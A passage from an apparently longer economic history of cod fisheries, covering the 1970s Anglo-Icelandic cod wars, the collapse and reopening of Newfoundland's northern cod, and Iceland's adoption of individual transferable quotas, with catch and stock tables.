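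The Coast Guard could cut a trawler's warp, the cable that tows the net, in one successful pass, while an arrest required stopping the trawler, boarding it and bringing it to port. In terms of the Gordon-Schaefer model, net cutting raised the cost of a day's fishing for British boats but not for Icelandic ones. Losing enough nets would make a British voyage unprofitable, regardless of which country was right about the law.

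British crews painted over their boats' names, fished in convoys and tried to ram the Icelandic patrol ships. The British government hired tugs to obstruct the patrol ships and sent Nimrod aircraft, normally used to watch the Soviet navy, to report their positions. These measures were not enough, and in May 1973 the skippers threatened to go home. Britain sent in the Navy on 19 May. Frigates and patrol ships collided repeatedly that summer, and an Icelandic engineer died while repairing his ship after one collision.

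Iceland said it would break off diplomatic relations on 3 October if the warships were still inside the 50-mile limit. Joseph Luns, the secretary general of NATO, persuaded Britain to withdraw them if the Icelandic prime minister, Ólafur Jóhannesson, came to London to negotiate.

### What Britain kept in 1973

Guðmundsson writes that the resulting agreement allowed Britain 130,000 tons of cod a year. In the text printed by Iceland's parliament, *Tillaga til þingsályktunar um heimild fyrir ríkisstjórnina til að ganga frá bráðabirgða* (1973), the figure is an estimate of the total British catch, with no mention of cod. It was also not a limit. Prime Minister Edward Heath told MPs that if the boats caught more, "that would be all the better for us" (Hansard, 1973).

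The real restrictions were on which boats could fish and where. Britain had to exclude 30 of the trawlers that had fished off Iceland in 1971, leaving 139, and could not send freezer or factory ships. About a sixth of the disputed area was closed to British boats at any one time, in addition to some conservation areas and grounds reserved for small Icelandic boats. If the Coast Guard caught a trawler breaking the rules, it had to call the nearest British support ship to check the facts. The offender then lost its place on the list of permitted boats, without any Icelandic court being involved.

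*Fishing treaty approved* (1973), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, said the deal cut the British catch by 50,000 tons. Iceland had reportedly been ready to accept a catch of 156,000 tons in July 1972, before it extended its fishing limit. By spring 1973 it was offering 117,000 tons and Britain was asking for 145,000. The final figure was almost exactly halfway between those two, and well below what Iceland would reportedly have accepted a year earlier.

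### The judgment of 1974

Britain continued its case at the International Court of Justice. In May 1974 it told the court that the interim agreement did not change either country's legal rights, and in July the judges ruled by ten votes to four.

The International Court of Justice held that Iceland could not enforce its 50-mile limit against Britain or unilaterally exclude British boats from the waters between 12 and 50 miles. Because Iceland depended so heavily on coastal fishing, it had a preferential right to a larger share when there were too few fish for everyone. That share could change with circumstances, and Iceland's preference did not extinguish the rights of a country that had fished there for generations. Both governments had to negotiate in good faith for an equitable division, taking account of Iceland's dependence, Britain's established fishing, the interests of other countries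 and the need to conserve the stock.

The judges did not say what the division should be, so the two governments could have argued for years about the numbers even if Iceland had accepted the ruling, which it did not. Until November 1975, the 1973 agreement governed the fishing, on terms better for Iceland than the Court's interim order. After that, Britain could cite the judgment as proof that its trawlers were in international waters, but it could not make Iceland comply. The Court had also applied the law as it stood in 1974, while most governments were at a conference to replace it.

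### The winter of 1975 and 1976

A new Icelandic government extended the limit to 200 miles in October 1975. British trawlers mostly worked within 50 miles, so for them the dispute was about the same water as before. It began when the interim agreement ran out in November.

By then there were fewer fish to share. Scientists from both countries examined an Icelandic report on the stocks and agreed that boats were catching too many fish. Roy Hattersley, who led the British delegation, seemed surprised and said the issue needed a political solution. Other countries settled quickly. Hansard for February 1976 records that Belgium and West Germany reached agreements on 28 and 29 November 1975, and that Belgium accepted a catch of 6,500 tonnes a year, of which no more than 1,500 could be cod.

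The Royal Navy returned on 25 November. In *Þriðja þorskastríðið. Frá stjórnmálaslitum til sátta*, an essay on the Icelandic Coast Guard's website, Pálsson counts 54 rammings between December and May, and 48 cut trawl warps. On 27 March the frigate HMS Diomede tried 27 times to ram the patrol ship Baldur, and went home with a gash about eight metres long in its side. On 6 May HMS Falmouth hit the Týr so hard that the patrol ship heeled over 70 degrees. The Týr righted itself and cut the gear of the trawler it had been chasing, and Falmouth rammed the Týr again.

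ICE Case Studies, a collection on conflict and the environment, gives a total of 22 British frigates, with no more than six to nine there at once. Guðmundsson puts the number at 20 to 30. Iceland had at most eight ships, including converted trawlers. Pálsson names Diomede, Falmouth, Leander and Eastbourne as frigates that had to go home for repairs that spring. Eastbourne never returned to normal service. The frigates were light, fast ships designed to hunt submarines, and they were poorly suited to collisions.

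Icelandic ships were damaged too, and the ramming of the Týr put one of the most effective wire-cutting ships out of action for a time. But the number of trawlers on the grounds is a better measure of who was winning. There were 53 on 23 April. On 3 May their crews threatened to leave unless they got better protection and money for lost catches. Britain sent two more frigates but no money, and by 8 May only 14 trawlers remained. According to Hansard, the foreign secretary, Anthony Crosland, told MPs on 19 May that many had since come back and were fishing at a better rate, so the Navy had perhaps not quite lost control. Even so, Britain was using a great many warships to protect a small catch, and word had leaked out that much of it had become cat food.

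### An offer of 28 per cent

In February 1976 James Callaghan, then foreign secretary, said Britain had offered to let Iceland set the total allowable catch at any level it liked, with Britain taking 28% of it (Hansard, 1976).

In theory, this plan would have dealt with the overfishing. Iceland would have set the total catch and, with Britain's share fixed at 28%, kept 72% of the resource rent at any level of fishing. Iceland would therefore have done best by choosing the same total as a sole owner. But the plan required British boats to stop at 28%, and after Heath's remark about the 130,000 tonnes, Icelanders had some reason to doubt that they would.

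Iceland turned down Britain's offer. The two prime ministers had also discussed a two-year agreement allowing Britain 55,000 tonnes of cod and 10,000 tonnes of other fish, but ministers from the Progressive Party, the junior partner in Iceland's coalition, rejected that too. On 19 February Iceland broke off diplomatic relations with Britain, the only time one NATO member did so with another during the Cold War. By then the dispute was about who should have the fish, and Iceland expected that the law would soon give it all of them.

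Britain and Iceland settled the dispute in Oslo on 1 June, with Norway's foreign minister as mediator. Accounts of the terms differ. Guðmundsson says the agreement allowed 30 trawlers. Pálsson gives an average of 24 at a time and a catch of 50,000 tonnes, while others put the catch at 30,000. In the Commons the opposition spokesman, Francis Pym, said the deal meant less than half of an earlier proposal of 65,000 tons, which fits the lower figure. A catch of 50,000 tonnes in six months would have been a faster rate than the one Icelandic ministers had just refused. If 50,000 was an annual rate, it comes to 25,000 for the six months, which is close to the lower figure. In either case, the agreement controlled fishing mainly by limiting the number of trawlers. Crosland told MPs that this was the only satisfactory method because quotas had not worked.

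### Why Iceland won

Steinsson defines the winner of a cod war as the side whose last offer before Iceland extended its fishing limit was closer to the outcome. By that test Iceland won all four, which is surprising for a country of about 200,000 people facing a nuclear power.

The usual explanation for Britain's concessions is that NATO needed Keflavik, the American base in Iceland used to watch Soviet submarines entering the Atlantic. Icelandic ministers threatened to leave the alliance in 1958 and 1960. When Britain settled in 1961, Foreign Secretary Alec Douglas-Home said that the defence of the North Atlantic mattered more than the trawler owners of the Humber ports, Hull and Grimsby. In 1973 Britain withdrew its warships after NATO Secretary General Joseph Luns intervened. In May 1976 some 10,000 people rallied in Reykjavik against the base, and the United States finally pressed Britain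 to give in.

But Iceland already had the base in 1952, and Britain still let the landing ban run for four years. NATO could act only by unanimous agreement, so Britain could block any formal action. In February 1976 Callaghan and the prime minister, Harold Wilson, told the West German chancellor that the allies overrated Iceland's importance. That spring, even the Soviet ambassador advised Iceland to settle. An Icelandic diplomat guessed that Moscow feared its own allies might try to leave the Warsaw Pact if Iceland left NATO.

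Most Icelandic ministers wanted to stay in the alliance, but public opinion made the threats believable. In September 1960 Prime Minister Ólafur Thors told Harold Macmillan that he agreed with him completely but could not give way, because the communists would then take over. This was partly a bargaining line, but his majority was too small to pass a compromise. Callaghan met the same obstacle 16 years later, when he complained that Iceland's ministers had come to London unable to negotiate.

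Few people in Britain cared as much, and most of those who did lived in a few ports, but they had influence. Jóhannesson quotes a Foreign Office official who admitted that the trawler owners had a veto over any settlement of the landing ban. Crosland was MP for Grimsby, one of those ports. This concentrated interest helps explain why Britain kept starting fights it later abandoned.

Icelanders have also blamed individuals, above all Andrew Gilchrist, Britain's ambassador from 1956 to 1959, who told visiting journalists that all fishermen were born liars. Jóhannesson is sceptical, because London mostly ignored Gilchrist's telegrams, including his early warnings that the landing ban had failed, and two very similar disputes broke out long after he left.

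Changes in the law seem to best explain what Britain gave up permanently. It accepted a 12-mile limit the year after a compromise based on that width had nearly passed at Geneva. It never recognised the 50-mile limit, which had much less support, and in 1973 made only a temporary agreement to end a dangerous confrontation. It accepted 200 miles when that limit was about to become general. Crosland told MPs on 7 June 1976 that 13 countries had already declared 200-mile limits and that Canada, the United States and Norway were about to follow (Hansard, 1976). NATO and the wire cutters made it harder for Britain to delay, and the change in the law meant it had nothing to gain by delaying.

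Britain also wanted a zone of its own. It had claimed the oil under the North Sea, and it supported 200-mile zones at the UN conference while sending frigates to oppose Iceland's. The Icelandic prime minister raised this with Wilson in June 1975. In February 1976 the MP Evan Luard said that much of the British fishing industry cared more about reserving fish at home than about fishing off Iceland. Callaghan replied that such limits should come by agreement. Four months later Crosland explained that Britain and the European Economic Community (EEC) would soon adopt 200-mile limits, and that any claim to fish off Iceland would then disappear.

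Once Norway and Canada had decided to close their waters to foreign boats, Britain's opposition to wide zones only delayed the protection of its own waters. Hansard records the Commons considering the bill for a British 200-mile limit on 10 December 1976, nine days after the last British trawlers left Icelandic waters. The limit took effect in January 1977.

### Where the trawlers went

About 169 British trawlers, not counting freezer ships, fished off Iceland in 1971. The 1973 agreement cut the number allowed to 139, and the Oslo agreement cut the average number on the fishing grounds to 24. From December 1976 there were none. The EEC took over the negotiations for a longer agreement, but British trawlers did not regain their old access.

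Trawler owners predicted that 60 vessels would stop work and 9,000 people would lose their jobs. James Johnson, an MP from Hull, also spoke of 60 vessels, 20 each from Hull, Grimsby and Fleetwood, but put the job losses at 500 men on deck and two or three times as many ashore. John Prescott, another Hull MP, called the 9,000 figure hysterical and thought the owners were using it to get compensation. Crosland could find no basis for it, and the big fish processors in Grimsby expected no redundancies. People with something to gain or defend made all these forecasts within a week of the settlement. But according to Hansard, an MP told the Commons on 16 June that owners were already laying up many vessels.

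Losing access to Icelandic waters was only part of the reason Britain's distant-water fleet shrank. Norway, Canada and others closed their waters at about the same time, and Crosland had warned that the fleet would shrink in any case. Many of the older trawlers were scrapped, so ICE Case Studies is too optimistic in saying that British fishermen had adapted to other areas by the time the Oslo agreement lapsed. Other trawlers became safety ships for North Sea oil rigs, and in 1982 the Navy took five Hull trawlers to the Falklands War as minesweepers.

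The owners received compensation soon after the dispute, but many crewmen did not, because they had signed on voyage by voyage. In June 1976 the government acknowledged that men without regular contracts could miss out on redundancy benefits and, according to Hansard, promised to discuss a remedy with the unions. Pálsson writes that the crews waited decades for small payments, and that many of the men had died by the time the money came.

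Some of the fishing moved closer to home. During the June 1976 debate, Pym had asked what would happen to the inshore fleet, and another MP, Bruce Douglas-Mann, wanted the government to stop British trawlers from overfishing British waters as well as foreign ones. Their concern proved justified in the late 1970s, when large freezer trawlers from Hull turned to the mackerel off Cornwall and western Scotland, where smaller British boats were already fishing.

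## Newfoundland cod after the foreign fleets left

Off Newfoundland, Canada got nearly everything that Iceland had fought for. It claimed a 200-mile fishing zone on 1 January 1977, and most of the foreign boats left without a fight. The northern cod, a stock that lives off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, was almost entirely inside the zone. *The Northern Cod Crisis*, a background paper for Canada's Parliament, put the share outside at about 3% to 5% on average through the year (Emery, 1992).

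The cod recovered for about a decade. They then almost vanished, and Canada closed the fishery in 1992, even though a sole owner should have been able to rebuild the stock and maintain it.

### The foreign peak

In the century before 1950, fishermen took about 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year without obvious harm to the stock. Trawlers then arrived that could fish the deep water at the edge of the continental shelf, where the cod gather to spawn. Baird, Bishop and Murphy, in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, list 12 foreign countries that fished the stock in 1968. Portugal took 152,000 tonnes, Spain 131,000 tonnes, the Soviet Union 118,000 tonnes and Iceland 68 tonnes.

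The figures below come from *Assessment of the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL* (Regular, Skanes and colleagues, 2025). The spawning stock is the weight of fish old enough to breed. The spawning stock estimates come from a recent model, so nobody had them at the time.

| Year | Recorded catch, tonnes | Canada's share | Catch limit, tonnes | Spawning stock, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
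| 1962 | 507,000 | 28% | None | 1,508,000 |
| 1968 | 810,000 | 15% | None | 947,000 |
| 1974 | 373,000 | 10% | 657,000 | 702,000 |
| 1976 | 214,000 | 29% | 300,000 | 351,000 |
| 1978 | 139,000 | 74% | 135,000 | 189,000 |
| 1984 | 232,000 | 87% | 266,000 | 488,000 |
| 1988 | 269,000 | 90% | 266,000 | 853,000 |
| 1991 | 172,000 | 71% | 190,000 | 600,000 |
| 1995 | 413 | 100% | 0 | 10,000 |

Before 1977 an international commission managed the fishing beyond Canada's 12-mile limit. Its first catch limit for northern cod, in 1973, was 666,000 tonnes, but fleets could catch only 355,000. The Northern Cod Review Panel, which the Canadian government appointed in 1989, called the commission "a total failure" as an agency for conservation. The Gordon-Schaefer model would predict a similar failure with 13 countries fishing one stock.

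Canada cut the foreign allocations and chose a cautious target for its own boats. Under a rule called F0.1, managers stop adding fishing effort when one more unit would increase the long-run catch by only a tenth as much as the first unit did. For northern cod this meant taking roughly a fifth of the catchable fish each year. Until 1983 Canada aimed for only 80% of that rate so the stock could rebuild.

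The plan seemed to work. Foreign boats took only 10% of the catch by 1982, and the total catch limit almost doubled between 1978 and 1984. Canada's catch rose from about 36,000 tonnes in 1974 to 214,000 in 1983.

### Competition among Canadians

Canadian companies and fishermen started investing before most of the new fish existed. Emery describes widespread optimism after 1977 and heavy borrowing for boats and processing plants. In 1982 a federal task force under Michael Kirby forecast that Canada's quota for northern cod would reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987. The total limit for all countries never exceeded 266,000 tonnes in those years. Those who had bought trawlers or built plants for a 400,000-tonne quota had too much capacity.

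By 1981 many of the companies were in trouble, with weak sales in the United States, high interest rates and expensive fuel. The banks and the industry pressed the federal government for help. In 1984 the federal and Newfoundland governments merged several failing companies into one, Fishery Products International, which they largely owned until they sold it in 1987. Governments also owned some of the middle-distance boats that set gillnets for cod. Unemployment insurance, which had covered self-employed fishermen since 1957, helped many people through the months when they could not fish.

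There were humane reasons for this support in a province with few other jobs. But public money lowers the private cost of fishing. If subsidies halved the cost of effort in the earlier open-access example, boats could break even with the stock at 10% of its unfished level instead of 20%. Canada had a catch limit to prevent such depletion, but the support kept more boats and plants in business than the limit could supply, and their owners and workers all needed a high limit.

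The Kirby task force recommended putting the industry's financial health before employment. It noted that most people familiar with the fishery thought federal decisions had put employment first or, at best, given the two equal weight.

Canadians also disagreed about who should have the cod. In winter the fish spawned offshore, where trawlers caught them. In summer the survivors swam to the coast to feed, and fishermen in small boats caught them there with traps, nets and lines. Trawling therefore left fewer cod for the inshore fishermen. Between 1982 and 1986 the inshore catch fell from 113,000 tonnes to 72,000, while the offshore catch, including what foreign boats took, rose from 117,000 to 179,000.

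Some inshore fishermen responded by buying bigger boats and setting gillnets up to 50 miles out. This let them catch the cod before the fish reached their neighbours, who complained to the Northern Cod Review Panel. In Ottawa, officials in the finance and economic departments thought the Department of Fisheries and Oceans gave too much fish to the inshore boats. Fisheries and Oceans replied that the shares had hardly changed.

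A minister in this position can give one group more fish only by taking some from another or by raising the total allowed catch. Raising the total is much easier, and for several years the scientific advice allowed it. The department was also testing separate quotas for the offshore companies, but those quotas did not determine how large the total should be.

### How the estimate went wrong

Nobody can count cod directly, so scientists estimated the stock partly from how much the trawlers caught per unit of fishing effort. In the Gordon-Schaefer model this catch rate is *qx*, where *x* is the stock and *q* is the share of it that one unit of effort catches. If *q* stays the same, halving the stock halves the catch rate.

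But trawlers look for dense schools rather than fishing at random, and cod can keep gathering in dense schools as their numbers fall. Suppose there are 100 schools and a skipper needs a day to find one and fill the nets. Later only 50 schools remain, but the skipper has better sonar and knows where the fish gather, so the job still takes a day. The stock has halved, *q* has doubled, and the catch rate is the same. A scientist who assumes *q* is constant will conclude that the stock hasn't changed.

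According to Baird and colleagues, catch rates off Newfoundland more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, partly because the fleet was getting better at fishing. Scientists estimating the size of the stock also had surveys by research ships, which always indicated fewer cod than the catch rates did. They usually settled on an estimate about midway between the two, though they had no particular reason to trust both equally.

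The 1984 and 1985 surveys gave low estimates, but the water had been unusually cold and the scientists suspected that the ships had missed fish. The 1986 survey found far more cod than earlier ones had, so the two kinds of evidence seemed to agree. The estimate the scientists were most confident in, made in 1987, was badly wrong.

| | 1987 assessment | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Cod aged four and over | About 1.5 million tonnes | About 60% of the earlier estimate |
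| Catch allowed by the F0.1 rule | About 290,000 tonnes for 1988 | 125,000 tonnes for 1989 |
| Fishing mortality | 0.21 | 0.45 or higher |

Fishing mortality is the rate at which fishing kills fish. At a rate of 0.21, fishing alone would remove about 19% of the fish in a year, and at 0.45 about 36%. The higher rate comes from *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), in which the review panel's chairman concluded that the rate since 1977 had been at least double the target.

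Whether a catch is safe depends on the size of the stock. A catch of 266,000 tonnes is 18% of a stock of 1.5 million tonnes, which is close to the target, but 30% of a stock of 900,000 tonnes. The government could therefore overfish even if it kept to its catch limit every year.

Managers had also ended the rebuilding plan early because of the error. They moved to the higher fishing rate after 1983 because they believed the spawning stock had reached its target of 1.2 to 1.8 million tonnes. Regular and colleagues now estimate that it was about 427,000 tonnes in 1983.

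Inshore fishermen had said for years that something was wrong. Harris thought their scepticism might have served as a warning if scientists had been less committed to the idea that the plan was working. That seems fair, although the inshore catch was not a reliable guide either, since it recovered to 113,000 tonnes in 1990, two years before the closure.

### From 235,000 tonnes to zero

Early in 1989 the fisheries minister learned that the F0.1 rule now allowed only 125,000 tonnes. He set the catch limit at 235,000 tonnes, which he said would "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". The total catch came to 254,000 tonnes because foreign boats were fishing just outside Canada's 200-mile zone.

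In early 1990 the Harris panel called for an immediate cut in fishing mortality to 0.30 or less, and then to 0.20. The government accepted most of the panel's recommendations but refused to lower that year's catch limit again, leaving it at about 199,000 tonnes. The next year's limit was 190,000 tonnes. The assessment error can't explain these decisions, since ministers had the corrected figures by then.

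In February 1992 the government cut the catch limit to 120,000 tonnes. On 2 July the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, a Newfoundlander, announced a moratorium that was meant to last two years but lasted until 2024.

Emery writes that the fishery supported about 31,000 jobs directly and indirectly in 1991, nine-tenths of them in Newfoundland and Labrador. *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) puts job losses after the closure at 30,000. Many of the people who lost their jobs could not easily do other work. Probe International's *Unnatural Disaster* (2000), which blames politics for the collapse, reports that 83% of the province's fishermen had not finished secondary school.

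### What killed the cod

The most familiar explanation for the collapse is overfishing by Canadians. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman examined six Canadian cod populations that had collapsed by 1993. If the cause had been too few young fish joining the stocks, the generations that should have been breeding at the time of the collapse would have started out small. The researchers found no sign that they had, and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20%. In *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, the same researchers examined 20 stocks and found very high fishing mortality in the years before the collapses.

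Regular and colleagues, by contrast, estimate from a model that about 93% of the northern cod aged five and over died in 1992, and that fishing caused less than a tenth of those deaths. They attribute part of the rest to hunger. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991 and has never fully recovered. Scientists at Fisheries and Oceans Canada link the wider collapse of marine life in the area to both extreme cold and overfishing.

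The recorded catches look too small to explain the decline in cod. In the model, the total weight of cod fell by about 1.27 million tonnes between 1991 and 1993, while boats reported catching 213,000 tonnes in 1991 and 1992. If the government had held the catch to 125,000 tonnes a year from 1989 to 1991, about 270,000 more tonnes would have been left in the sea. On these figures, a prompt cut would have saved some breeding fish but probably not the fishery.

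However, the modellers assumed that the true catch was at most 1.5 times the recorded catch up to 1991, and at most twice the recorded catch in the years just after. The model would therefore count any catch above those limits as natural deaths. It also relies on tags that scientists attach to live cod and fishermen return when they catch them, so it would count caught cod as natural deaths if their tags were never returned. Regular and colleagues accept that unreported fishing could explain part of the deaths.

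Catches have risen since 2020 but tag returns have not, and the tags implied less fishing than the reported catches did. The department's scientists therefore left the recent tags out of their 2026 assessment. Tag returns could have been unreliable in 1992 too, when fishermen had more to hide.

The two accounts also disagree about the years before the collapse. Baird and colleagues thought the stock had stopped growing in 1984. In the newer model, the spawning stock kept growing until 1989, when it was nearly as large as in the mid-1950s. If that is right, Canada's zone was a success for 12 years, until a disaster that no owner could have prevented. More independent evidence supports the earlier view, that Canada had overfished a stock it believed to be healthy. Cold and hunger probably made the final decline much faster, but nobody has settled how much of it they caused.

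Foreign fishing outside the line is the weakest of the explanations. The dispute over it later led Canada to seize a Spanish trawler, the Estai. European boats under-reported their catches. Canada estimated that they took 41,900 tonnes of northern cod outside the line in 1991, while their governments reported about 24,500. But from 1978 to 1991 Canadian boats took about 84% of a recorded catch of three million tonnes. Even if the true foreign catch was twice the recorded one, Canada's share was above 70%.

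### Reopening

The spawning stock had fallen to about 10,000 tonnes by 1995. The government reopened a small inshore fishery in 1998 and set a limit of 9,000 tonnes for 1999, when the spawning stock was only 35,000 tonnes. Fishing mortality rose to about 0.20, the rate Harris had recommended for a much larger stock. The government closed the fishery again in 2003. Small inshore fisheries resumed in 2006, and by 2017 the spawning stock had reached about 450,000 tonnes.

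The moratorium ended partly because scientists changed how they judged the stock's condition. Canada puts a stock in the "critical zone", where managers should keep catches as low as possible, when it falls below a limit reference point. For northern cod, this limit was the average spawning stock of the 1980s until 2023, when scientists replaced it with a considerably lower one, 40% of the stock that would give the maximum sustainable yield. The 2021 stock, about 400,000 tonnes by either method, was 52% of the old limit and 116% of the new one.

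The change was defensible, since the new model covered 30 more years of data. But the 2024 assessment found that even with no catch, the stock had no better than an even chance of growing over the next three years. The government still reopened the commercial fishery that summer. It authorised a catch of 21,317 tonnes from all sources for the 2024–25 season and doubled this to 42,867 tonnes for 2025–26.

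This time the scientists had been too pessimistic. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) put the spawning stock at twice the limit reference point. The department's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimated it at 542,000 tonnes, or 2.3 times the limit, with a 70% chance that the stock was in the "healthy zone". Capelin had become more plentiful. VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in 'Healthy Zone,' Quotas Increased* (2026) reported that the government raised the quotas by 55% in June 2026. Forward gives the new total as 59,000 tonnes.

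Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* argues that the stock's improved status comes largely from changed benchmarks rather than more cod. The conservation group is right about the benchmarks, which the department has lowered further since 2024, but it understates the growth in the stock. The department's estimate of the spawning stock rose by 60% between 2024 and 2026, to 542,000 tonnes. That is still only about a third of the estimate for 1962.

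The estimates also remain uncertain. Regular and colleagues put the 2022 spawning stock at 462,000 tonnes, but the 2026 assessment cut that figure by 39%, to 284,000 tonnes. The cut was about as large as the one that shocked the government in 1989, but the error did much less damage because boats were catching so little. Fishing killed about 4% of the older cod in 2025, when the recorded catch was 28,000 tonnes. The new quota is about twice that catch, so another error of this size would matter more. With removals of about 64,000 tonnes a year, roughly the new quota plus other catches, the department's scientists estimate a 44% chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026.

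Canadians have also started arguing again about who gets the cod. Three days after VOCM reported the increase, *Discontent Grows in Labrador Over Cod Fishery Expansion* (Fagan, 2026) described complaints from several sources in Labrador. About a fifth of the previous year's catch had come from waters off Labrador's southern coast.

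## How quotas ended the race inside some national zones

Iceland nearly lost its cod the way Canada did. In 1976, the year the last British trawlers left, the spawning stock weighed about 147,000 tonnes. It had more than doubled by 1980, helped by an unusually large generation born in 1973. By 1983 it was back to 147,000 tonnes, according to estimates by the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute (2026), which advises the Icelandic government on catches. Foreign boats took very little cod in those years, so it was Icelandic boats that had undone the recovery.

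### More boats, fewer days

Since the Second World War, Icelandic owners had been investing in boats faster than the value of their catch grew. In *The Effects of Introducing Transferable Property Rights on Fleet Capacity*, Runolfsson and Arnason calculate that the value of fishing capital grew by more than 1,200% between 1945 and 1983, while the real value of the catch grew by 300%. Each unit of capital therefore earned less than a third as much as it had in 1945. The 200-mile zone didn't stop this. Iceland had 53 deep-sea stern trawlers in 1975 and 103 in 1984, and the government had encouraged the investment with public money after the herring collapsed.

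Iceland set overall catch limits for its bottom-living fish when it gained control of the zone, but found them hard to enforce. In 1977 it began limiting fishing days instead. Deep-sea trawlers could fish for cod on 323 days that year, but on only 215 in 1981. Over the same period, the total cod catch rose from 340,000 to 465,000 tonnes. New boats could still join the fishery, and owners with fewer days had reason to catch more on each one. The government then had to cut the days again, leaving expensive trawlers idle for more of the year.

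In 1983 Icelandic government scientists reported that fish stocks were in bad condition and recommended less fishing. Fishermen called this the "black report". Bogason (2021), who represents the country's small-boat owners, writes that the quotas that followed began as a "temporary action". After a heated meeting that December, the Fisheries Association, which brought together boat owners, processors and fishermen, asked for a one-year trial of individual quotas. The upper chamber of parliament passed the quota law with 11 votes out of 20, the minimum it needed.

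Boat owners already had some experience with individual quotas. Iceland had given them to herring boats in 1975 and made them tradable in 1979. By the late 1990s the herring catch was almost ten times as large as in 1975, and the number of boats had fallen from about 65 to between 30 and 40. Most of the industry had also been losing money since 1981, which probably did more to change owners' minds about quotas.

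### What a guaranteed share changes

An individual transferable quota (ITQ) is a tradable right to a fixed share of the total allowable catch. It addresses the second of the two races described earlier, the rush to catch fish before the season closes.

Suppose ten equally fast boats fish under a total limit of 100,000 pounds, and the fish sells for $3 a pound. Each boat lands 10,000 pounds before the closure and earns $30,000. If one owner spends $10,000 a year to double a boat's speed, that boat lands about 18,200 pounds and earns about $54,500. That owner is $14,500 better off, while the other nine earn less. When they buy faster boats too, each boat lands 10,000 pounds again, and every owner is $10,000 a year worse off than at the start.

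If each boat has a quota of 10,000 pounds, going faster doesn't increase its catch, so owners have no reason to pay for extra speed. They can wait for good weather or a better price. If they can trade quotas, an owner who spends $1 to catch a pound of fish can buy out one who spends $2, and both can gain. Fewer boats are then needed for the same catch.

Quotas do less to protect the stock than to end the race, because when an owner secretly lands extra fish, others bear most of the damage. Protecting the stock still requires a sensible total catch limit and checks on landings. However, owners who expect to keep their quotas for years may support a lower catch now, because a fixed share is worth more if the stock grows.

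### Iceland's leaky system

Iceland's first quotas had two large exemptions, one of which let owners who disliked their quotas choose limited fishing days instead from 1985. Thordarson, an Icelandic witness, told Canada's Parliament that boats could leave the quota system and later return with new shares (openparliament.ca). A good catch during that time could therefore lead to a larger quota when the boat returned, which gave owners another reason to race.

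Boats under ten gross tons (a measure of a vessel's volume) were also exempt, so the race for fish moved into smaller boats. Runolfsson and Arnason report that the number of active small boats rose from 978 in 1984 to 1,599 in 1990.

The government also set the overall limit too high. The Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *COD Gadus morhua* (2026) lists the scientific advice, the official limit and the catch for each year. From 1984 to 1990, scientists recommended catching a total of 1.85 million tonnes of cod, ministers allowed 2.11 million, and boats caught 2.42 million. The catch was 31% above the advice, and the official limits allowed roughly half of the excess.

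Parliament passed a general quota law in 1990. It abolished the option of fishing days, brought boats over six tons into the system and made the quota shares permanent and almost freely tradable. But ministers still set the total catch too high. For the 1992/93 season, scientists advised a limit of 154,000 tonnes and the government allowed 205,000. In 1993 the spawning stock fell to about 112,000 tonnes, the lowest estimate in a series that starts in 1955. A modelling study, *On the rational utilization of the Icelandic cod stock*, concluded that catches had to fall substantially from their 1993 level.

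Iceland's cod reached their lowest point nine years after the country introduced individual quotas. The quotas gave owners a reason to fish more cheaply, but they could not make up for a catch limit that allowed too much fishing.

### A rule for the total

In 1995 Iceland adopted a rule that tied the cod catch limit to the size of the stock. A committee had proposed taking roughly 22% of the cod aged four and over each year. According to Thordarson, consultations with politicians and the industry raised this to 25%. Scientists then overestimated the stock, as their Canadian colleagues had done off Newfoundland. The current estimate puts the catch in 2000 at 40% of the cod aged four and over.

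In 2007 the government lowered the figure to 20% and cut the limit from 193,000 tonnes to 130,000 for the next season. The year after, it allowed 160,000 tonnes, although the rule gave 124,000. Since the 2010/11 season the limit has matched the rule almost exactly.

Under the present rule, the catch limit is the average of the previous limit and 20% of the stock of cod aged four and over. The averaging is meant to limit changes from year to year. In 2026 scientists estimated these fish at 997,633 tonnes, 20% of which is 199,527 tonnes. Averaging that with the previous limit of 203,822 tonnes gives the recommended catch for 2026/27, 201,674 tonnes. If the spawning stock falls below 220,000 tonnes, the 20% falls in proportion.

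| Year | Cod catch, tonnes | Spawning stock, tonnes | Share of cod aged four and over caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 346,000 | 147,000 | 36% |
| 1980 | 432,000 | 376,000 | 30% |
| 1983 | 298,000 | 147,000 | 36% |
| 1993 | 251,000 | 112,000 | 35% |
| 2000 | 235,000 | 163,000 | 40% |
| 2007 | 172,000 | 204,000 | 23% |
| 2017 | 244,000 | 532,000 | 23% |
| 2025 | 219,000 | 368,000 | 20% |

The timing suggests that lighter fishing rebuilt the stock. On average, about 35% fewer young cod have joined it each year since the mid-1980s than in the three decades before, so good breeding years can't explain the increase. More of the cod now live long enough to grow large. Iceland also had no sudden die-off like the one that may have finished the Newfoundland stock, so some of the difference between the two countries could be luck.

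Icelanders land far less cod than in the 1950s, but catching it takes much less work. Catches for a given amount of fishing have risen since 1990 and are among the highest on record. In 2000, 183 trawlers landed 104,000 tonnes of cod. In 2024, 79 trawlers landed 124,000 tonnes, so the average trawler caught nearly three times as much. The number of boats fishing with longlines, which carry many baited hooks, fell from 530 to 90. The Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Fisheries overview* finds that fishing effort in Icelandic waters has fallen since 1991 for every method except handlines.

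The cod stock has shrunk since 2017, and the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute estimates its spawning weight in 2026 at about 377,000 tonnes. In its *Advisory recommendations for the upcoming fishing year* (2026), the institute expects no increase in the quota for two or three years. Two recent generations of cod are small in number, and several are growing slowly, probably because capelin are scarce.

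### Alaska's one-day season

The Pacific halibut fishery off Alaska shows what quotas can do when a working catch limit already exists. The stock of this large flatfish was in fairly good condition, but the rush to catch it was extreme.

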